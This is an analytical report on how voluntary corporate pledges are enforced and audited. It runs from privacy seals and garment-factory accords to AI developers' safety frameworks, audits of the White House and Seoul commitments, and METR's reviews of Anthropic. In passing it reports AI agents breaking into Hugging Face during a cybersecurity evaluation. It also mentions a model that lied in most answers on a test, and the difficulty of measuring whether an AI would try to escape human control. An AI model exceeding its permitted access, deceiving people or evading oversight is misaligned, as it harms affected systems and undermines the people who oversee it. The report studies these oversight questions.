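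The study has weaknesses. SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Edelman's findings and TRUSTe's reply could both be true if the changes were small. Edelman reasonably argues that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, but the results are better evidence of which sites sought the seal than of whether those sites kept their privacy promises.

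BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, a business self-regulation group, did better. It reviewed applicants in detail, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1 per cent) were untrustworthy, though the sample included too few certified sites for the difference from uncertified ones to be statistically significant. The scheme had a backlog and later closed to new applicants, which fits the trade-off between attracting members and upholding standards that Coglianese and Nash describe.

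The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe itself, alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 the company failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual checks its website promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, although Edelman reports that a seal could cost up to $7,999 a year. The FTC (2015) made the order final in March 2015. The case is a precedent for holding third-party verifiers liable when they promise the public to check companies and then don't.

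### The Bangladesh Accord and an unnamed defendant

A company can also make its promise enforceable by signing a contract with the people the promise affects. After the Rana Plaza factory collapsed in 2013, more than 200 clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union. The brands promised to have their suppliers' factories inspected and to make sure the factories could afford the repairs. If the Accord's committee could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration, and courts could then enforce the arbitrators' decision.

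The unions used that right twice in 2016, accusing two brands of failing to make suppliers fix dangerous buildings quickly enough and of not helping to pay for the work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases and published procedural documents, but withheld the brands' names. In 2017 the arbitrators rejected the brands' objections to hearing the claims, and both brands later settled. In the second settlement, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

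The Accord's signatories were named publicly, but the public never learned which of them paid, so fear of bad publicity about the breach can't explain much of the outcome. The unions knew from inspection reports which factories were unsafe and could trace each factory to its buyers, so they didn't need the public to find or punish a breach. The confidentiality may even have made it easier for the brands to settle.

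Few pledges can be enforced this way, because a company has to give somebody the right to sue it. The American companies Gap and Walmart joined a separate safety programme instead of the Accord, and it gave unions no such right. We also can't tell from two settlements how many of the Accord's other signatories kept their promises because of the threat of arbitration.

### Nike and the cost of speaking in public

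In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public defence of its labour record. Critics had accused the company's suppliers of low pay and dangerous conditions. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and to officials at universities whose sports teams bought its products. Kasky argued that some of these statements were false and broke California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising, which then let any member of the public sue.

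Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, which the US Constitution protects strongly even when a speaker gets facts wrong. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, which states can punish if it is false, because a company had made them to potential customers about its own products and operations. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled that year by promising $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a labour monitoring group, before any court had decided whether its statements were false.

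Nike held back its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the lawsuit. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that some companies will stay silent like this when disclosure becomes risky. In 2005 Nike published a new report and a list of its suppliers' factories. California's voters had narrowed the law in 2004 so that private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property.

### Answering for a safety framework in California and New York

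The deception doctrine may also cover AI developers' safety pledges, as Kelley Drye argued about the White House commitments. The difficulty is materiality, because the FTC would have to argue that the promise affected customers' decisions. People who choose a dating site care what it does with their own data, but a promise to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon mostly protects strangers. Such an effect is plausible for a bank or hospital that bought the model partly because of the developer's reputation for safety, but less so for someone who uses a free chatbot.

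California can sue a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework, whether or not any customer was misled. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A company also violates the act if it makes a materially false statement about complying with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

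SB 53 also makes it harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed. A company can weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers. These provisions should raise p, since outsiders can't easily see what happens inside an AI laboratory.

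The law still leaves companies to decide most of what they promise. It lists topics that a framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and uses outside evaluators, but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care's vague pollution code. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million by delaying a model to finish the tests its framework requires. A single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Deterrence would have to come from fines for repeated violations, or from how customers and investors reacted to a public lawsuit.

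Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

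### What signing the European code changes

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

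The legal duty applies to every company, whether or not it signs the code. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission checks whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that ignores the code would not be fined for breaking a promise as such, but it would lose its easiest way of showing that it had obeyed the law.

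The Commission's published list of signatories from August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Because the list shows who signed which chapter, readers can see that Meta and xAI made different choices, which a joint industry statement would have hidden.

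The Commission gave signatories a grace period, and its power to fine providers of these models began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation. The duties also apply to non-signatories, so if European enforcement changes how developers behave, comparing signatories with other companies will show only part of the effect.

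### Two lawsuits in November 2026

Neither of the best-known AI safety lawsuits of late 2026 seems to depend mainly on a broken pledge. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI because its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This complaint concerns the company's conduct, so a developer that had never published a safety promise could face it too. OpenAI's published framework could still matter as evidence of which precautions the company considered necessary.

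Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, as Kasky did, and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The nonprofits will have to show that they can sue under the 2004 restriction. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an advocacy group can qualify by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

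The nonprofits are using the companies' public statements as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. A chief executive who warns about AI in public therefore takes on some legal risk. If the suit succeeds, other developers will have a reason to talk less openly about the risks they see, much as Nike held back its report while Kasky's case was pending.

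## Audits: how far AI developers have kept the pledges they signed

Neither of those lawsuits will settle whether AI developers have kept the safety pledges they signed. Researchers and campaigners have tried to work that out company by company, mostly from what the companies publish about themselves. All the pledges they checked had named signatories. Nobody knows what the same companies would have done if they had made the same promises anonymously or through a trade association, so the audits can't show whether naming the companies helped.

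### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it), to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and to help users recognise AI-made images and audio.

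The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept these commitments. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. Two of them separately scored each company on each question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent), and the whole team discussed the rest.

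The average score is 52 per cent in the full version of the study. In the conference version, it is 53 per cent in the results and 54 per cent in the abstract. The table gives the conference version's scores.

| Company | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
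| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

Only IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored near the average. Six companies were well above it and seven well below. Small differences between companies mean little because the full version's scores are inconsistent. It lists Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83 per cent, but its average for the six forum members (74 per cent) is correct only with the lower scores in the table.

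The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September ones 45 per cent (43 in the full version). Both groups signed at least 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. That would be a selection effect, and the table supports it. The July group consists of Inflection and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Inflection signed when OpenAI did but scored the same as four of the September signatories. Being a large frontier developer seems to matter much more than when a company signed. The forum may also have helped, since it publishes technical reports partly meant to help members meet their commitments.

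### What a score of zero means

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The conference version gives the average as 22.9 per cent at one point, but this can't be right. No company scored on more than two of the three questions about weights, so the other five companies could bring the average to at most 20.8 per cent (10 of 48).

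A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence that the company kept the promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Inflection, one of the eleven, later told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, that it encrypted its weights and limited access to staff who had passed extra background checks. If Inflection had published this and the researchers had accepted it, the company would probably have received credit on two more questions and scored 43 per cent instead of 37.

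The scoring also treated promises that didn't apply to a company in two ways. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling them, which is one reason that commitment averaged 92 per cent. Inflection also got full marks for labelling, although it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. But companies that mostly don't build models got zero for protecting weights. Palantir, one of these companies, scored 11 of 30 points, or 37 per cent. Leaving out the questions on both labelling and weights would give it 7 of 23, or 30 per cent. Leaving out only those on weights would give it 11 of 27, or 41 per cent.

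Some points were easy to get. All sixteen companies got one for joining a forum on information sharing, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All sixteen also reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell the models. The companies kept both promises, but the promises probably didn't constrain any of them.

Other points depended on how the researchers read vague wording. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published on the first anniversary of the pledges, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies. He thought most companies technically met most of the commitments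 but often carried them out weakly. They had promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example, and he said a reward scheme "arguably complies" even if it excludes many problems with the models. Wang and colleagues gave half the companies zero for the same promise. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether a company had kept its pledge, even though its name was public.

### What the companies said

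The Brennan Center wrote to signatories in December 2024 and published their replies. Google went through the eight commitments one by one and listed its signing of two newer pledges, the Seoul safety commitments and an accord on elections, as evidence of progress. Palantir replied that it had concentrated on the "spirit" of the commitments, most of which it said were written for companies that develop foundation models. Microsoft had signed the White House commitments too, but its reply dealt only with the elections accord.

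Donald Trump became president again on 20 January 2025 and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. This did not cancel the commitments, which the companies had promised to follow until regulations covered the same issues. Google, Inflection and Palantir had replied in the days before he took office. Amazon replied eight days after, when Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". This is slight evidence that Amazon didn't think the pledge had ended when the government that had asked for it left office, but a company can easily make a public relations statement without acting on it.

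### The Munich election accord

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies promised to fight AI-generated audio, video and images that impersonate politicians or mislead voters about how to vote. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* names the signatories, which eventually numbered 27. One of their eight commitments was to be open with the public about what they were doing.

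The accord's signatories had three chances to report on their progress. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024. The accord invited updates on its website that September, and the Brennan Center asked in December. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85 per cent of the companies gave the senator some information, but fewer than half posted an update and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only six, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, replied all three times.

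Companies may take a senator more seriously than a think tank, as the experiments with neighbours and fellow students would suggest. They may also have lost interest after the year's elections.

Companies that did report covered an average of 66 per cent of the commitments. The Brennan Center rated each answer as showing that the company had met, partly met or not met a commitment, without checking the companies' claims. It set aside commitments that didn't apply, so the chip designer Arm was not marked down for having no policy on deceptive content. But the "not met" rating also covered companies that had filed no report, which received 65.5 per cent of those ratings, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The rest came from gaps in the reports. Anthropic, for instance, told Warner about seven commitments and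 left out educating the public.

Companies got credit for signing the accord without having to show results. By early 2025 the elections were over, and for many signatories, outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their promises.

### Seoul, where one promise had a date

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to assess severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

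Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so this promise is much easier to audit than the White House ones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had done so by December 2025. The table combines that list with the UK government's original list of signatories.

| | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
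| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the 20 signatories (60 per cent) kept their pledge. The share rises to 70 per cent if we count IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

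The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, so nine more had published one in the roughly ten months since signing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve in December 2025. Companies might have published anyway because European regulation was on its way, but that wouldn't easily explain why no others did so after March.

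The eight signatories missing from METR's count are evidence against the idea that naming is enough, although IBM and Samsung did publish something. The companies' names were on an official list, and METR posted a list of those that were late. A missing document is also among the easiest breaches to notice and trace, so p and q in the inequality c < p × q × S were both close to 1, and S must have been small. Some of these companies may have seen themselves as too far from the frontier for the promise to matter. Being held to a framework might also be a much greater burden than writing one.

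The pledge also required more than publishing on time. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully met it. Its list of failures included Mistral, but also Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks. An audit that checks what the frameworks contain might therefore fail companies that would pass a check for publication alone.

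### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. All scored low, which they think may be natural in a young field. More seriously, they found that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it has kept its word.

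Few outsiders can check whether AI developers keep their pledges. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. At that time, the most notable promises to commission an outside review came from Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had each promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Sixteen months after the deadline, the institute advised both companies to publish a full one.

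Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk from AI and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. The grades are probably better at ranking companies than at showing how safe any of them is.

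The index allows one rough comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and two that didn't, Alibaba and DeepSeek. On its scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Alibaba scored 0.87, almost the same as Z.ai, which signed (0.88). DeepSeek scored 0.47, between two other signatories, xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). The signatories had a small head start because signing in Seoul is itself one of the indicators. Among the weakest performers, then, a reader can infer very little from whether a company signed. But two non-signatories are too few to show the effect of signing, let alone the effect of publicly naming those who signed.

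### When a company rewrites its own pledge

According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the Seoul commitments allowed signatories to change their approach as long as they told the public and gave their reasons. A company that weakens its framework therefore hasn't necessarily broken the commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models got too close to a danger threshold.

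In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic made the most prominent change. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government asked for one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, changes much of this. The new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, separates recommendations for the whole industry "from what we can achieve as an individual company". Anthropic also promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk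 reports.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as a large loophole. As he understands it, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. If he is right, the new policy fits badly with the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model at all, though under that promise companies could set their own thresholds.

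The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay posted on two online forums. The employee had pushed for the change for about a year, thought that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and welcomed the move towards outside review. The employee wrote that the policy had always been open to revision, but that Anthropic was responsible for many people's impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in exactly this way.

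The reader's complaint is hard to dismiss. A promise that the company can rewrite is still worth something, because everyone can see the changes, but it is worth less than the promise people thought they had. Naming the company made it clear that the promise had changed and who had changed it, but didn't prevent the change. A company that pauses alone could fall behind its rivals, so c in the inequality may be larger than any loss of reputation.

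Revisions also make it harder to judge whether a company has kept its pledges. An auditor who compares Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 with its current policy applies an easier test than the 2023 promise. The same problem arises when companies weaken climate targets before the deadline. According to its website, Anthropic last updated the policy on 26 May 2026, only three months after version 3.0. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes like these.

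### METR's review of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published two assessments of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, based on unusually deep access to the company. A company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them, and Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for such a speedup.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on risks from automated R&D. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

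*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public could read in August with what METR could read. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Nothing in the public version was false, but it would have left a reader more confident than the company was that the factor was below two. The public could know this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

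Most of the METR staff who worked on the second assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable and may even be about safety, since faster rivals are part of the problem. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore can't follow the judgement calls that matter most.

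METR did secure some protection for its readers, because it could share its main conclusions freely and say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Unlike its pilot assessment early in 2026, the November assessments give a verdict on one named company. This is a step towards company-level reporting, but outsiders still have to take most of the reasoning on trust.

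Five days after the assessments came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons to be careful about what it left out.

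### The pledges of 30 November 2026

The latest promises are only days old. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced several steps the company was taking on its own while he argued for legislation. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei gives the main reasons as improving the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

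Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable, a delay it describes as an experiment.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because a delay can set one company back a lot while other companies continue at full speed.

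These named pledges are more specific than nearly anything in the White House list, and the delay and the 14-day wait include numbers. But outsiders can easily check only the pause on general release, because they would notice a new model going on sale. They can't see when a pretraining run starts or which model a researcher inside the company is using. METR might be able to find out if Anthropic gave it the same access again and let it publish the answer.

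The press reported the announcement within hours, and Lotz (2026) put the delay in the headline of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The press paid more attention to announcements of climate targets than to their results, so somebody will have to ask Anthropic in January whether it delayed pretraining, and what had improved by the time pretraining began.

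## Designing and tracking AI developers' safety pledges

Anyone who wants to know in January whether Anthropic kept its November promises will have to work out exactly what it promised, then find somebody who was able to check. Developers could make both easier by writing their pledges differently. Most of the evidence on how to do that comes from factories, power plants and climate targets, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

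### Naming the company and the person

A pledge should name the legal entity responsible for carrying it out and list the subsidiaries and contractors it covers. After the US government put large power plants' emissions in a searchable database, some owners seem to have let their unlisted plants get dirtier. An AI developer could similarly hand a training run to an affiliate that hasn't signed. This is probably harder in AI than in electricity, since few sites have enough chips for the largest runs, but listing affiliates is still worthwhile because it takes little work.

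Signatories can also change after they sign. Zhipu signed in Seoul and now calls itself Z.ai. Inflection signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. The pledge stayed with Inflection, but many of the people who could have kept it had left. A company could avoid this by promising that anyone who takes over its models or its team will inherit the pledge.

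It also helps to name an officer who is responsible for the pledge and controls the staff and budget needed to keep it. American chief executives and finance chiefs have had to personally certify their companies' accounts since 2002. Anthropic's original scaling policy created a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The garment studies offer only weak support for this approach, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

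### Wording that somebody can check

AI developers published a cluster of safety frameworks by about the time of the Paris summit, which suggests that deadlines help. This evidence applies directly to AI pledges because it concerns AI developers, but it has no comparison group.

Precise triggers matter as much as dates. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. One of its cases, described in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, concerns Google's framework, which promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.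 Google first said that the mode ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

If Google had promised new evaluations for any update that gains more than ten points on a listed test, Deep Think's 53.5-point gain would clearly have required them, whichever model it ran on.

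xAI did use a number. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The number didn't stop the release, but it let anyone see the conflict at once. A better text would also have listed which models the limit covered.

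Broad promises need splitting up. "We will protect our model weights" could become three promises:

- By the end of March, the company will encrypt every stored copy of the weights.
- By the end of June, it will limit access to staff who have passed a background check, and publish how many there are.
- By the end of September, it will pay an outside firm to try to steal the weights, and publish whether the firm succeeded.

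An auditor could mark each one separately, and none of them would help a thief.

A pledge needs stated criteria as well as a date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. An outsider could eventually learn when pretraining began, but couldn't tell what "satisfied" meant unless the company had listed its criteria beforehand.

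### Results, and the terms of the check

AI developers that sign a safety pledge should also agree to publish their results under their own names. Compliance in garment factories rose by a few percentage points once the public could see each factory's record. In contrast, members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program were publicly known but assessed themselves in private, and they cut pollution no faster than other companies.

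AI evaluators have no equivalent of the factory inspectors' list of several hundred yes-or-no questions, at least for the largest risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can yet support. Companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could test, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. The factory results therefore apply better to promises about procedure, such as running a test before release and publishing the result, than to claims about how safe a model is.

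Outsiders can sometimes catch procedural breaches on their own. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and test results. OpenAI had published the equivalent for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Both companies had promised the Biden administration such reports.

Checking what happens inside a company requires inside access, and the terms of that access matter a great deal. METR has reviewed Anthropic under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and got only minor changes. METR had agreed to those terms before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*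 (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still withhold evidence, as it did from the public version of METR's November assessment. Readers told only that "METR checked" can't tell which arrangement applied.

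Anthropic says it relies on evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

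METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, as it did over the August risk report, even though it is much smaller and the two are on friendly terms. A more serious problem is that a developer can revoke an evaluator's access. A fixed-term agreement that required any early end to be announced would at least make a withdrawal visible. Evidence from other industries gives outside checks only moderate support. Responsible Care's members seem to have cut pollution faster once they had to be certified, but TRUSTe skipped more than a thousand of the checks it had promised.

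### Someone with power to respond

Gap's suppliers improved when a failing grade began to put their orders at risk. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Six developers signed the White House Accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), which is described only as "morally binding" in the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

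Large customers could write a developer's promises into their contracts and reserve the right to leave if it breaks them. The Gap result applies only partly here, because Gap's suppliers needed Gap, while a bank that has built its software around one developer's model may need the developer more. Suppose a developer would save $20 million by skipping a promised test, and customers with $100 million in such contracts have a 50% chance of finding out. The developer's expected loss would exceed its saving only if customers holding more than $40 million of those contracts would leave after finding out.

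- If they would all leave, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × $100m = $50m, so the developer runs the test.
- If customers with only a fifth of the business would leave, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × $20m = $10m, so the developer skips it.

Insurers may be better placed than the public to hold developers to their pledges, since they can demand evidence the public never sees and can charge more or refuse a claim if a developer broke a listed promise. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI developers. Regulators have the clearest powers. California can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the EU can consider a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine.

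An industry body could also penalise developers that break their pledges. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine or expel a firm, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to belong. An AI body that developers could leave without losing any business would resemble the chemical industry's association, which struggled to discipline its members.

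Amodei describes a gentler pressure. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures. But it fits the experiments in which people cared most about an audience they would meet again, because AI companies compete for a small pool of researchers.

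Investors look like a weaker audience, since missed climate targets didn't move share prices. They may not object to caution, though. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the company announced its delays, but one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Trackers that already exist

Several organisations keep part of the record that a person would need to judge these promises.

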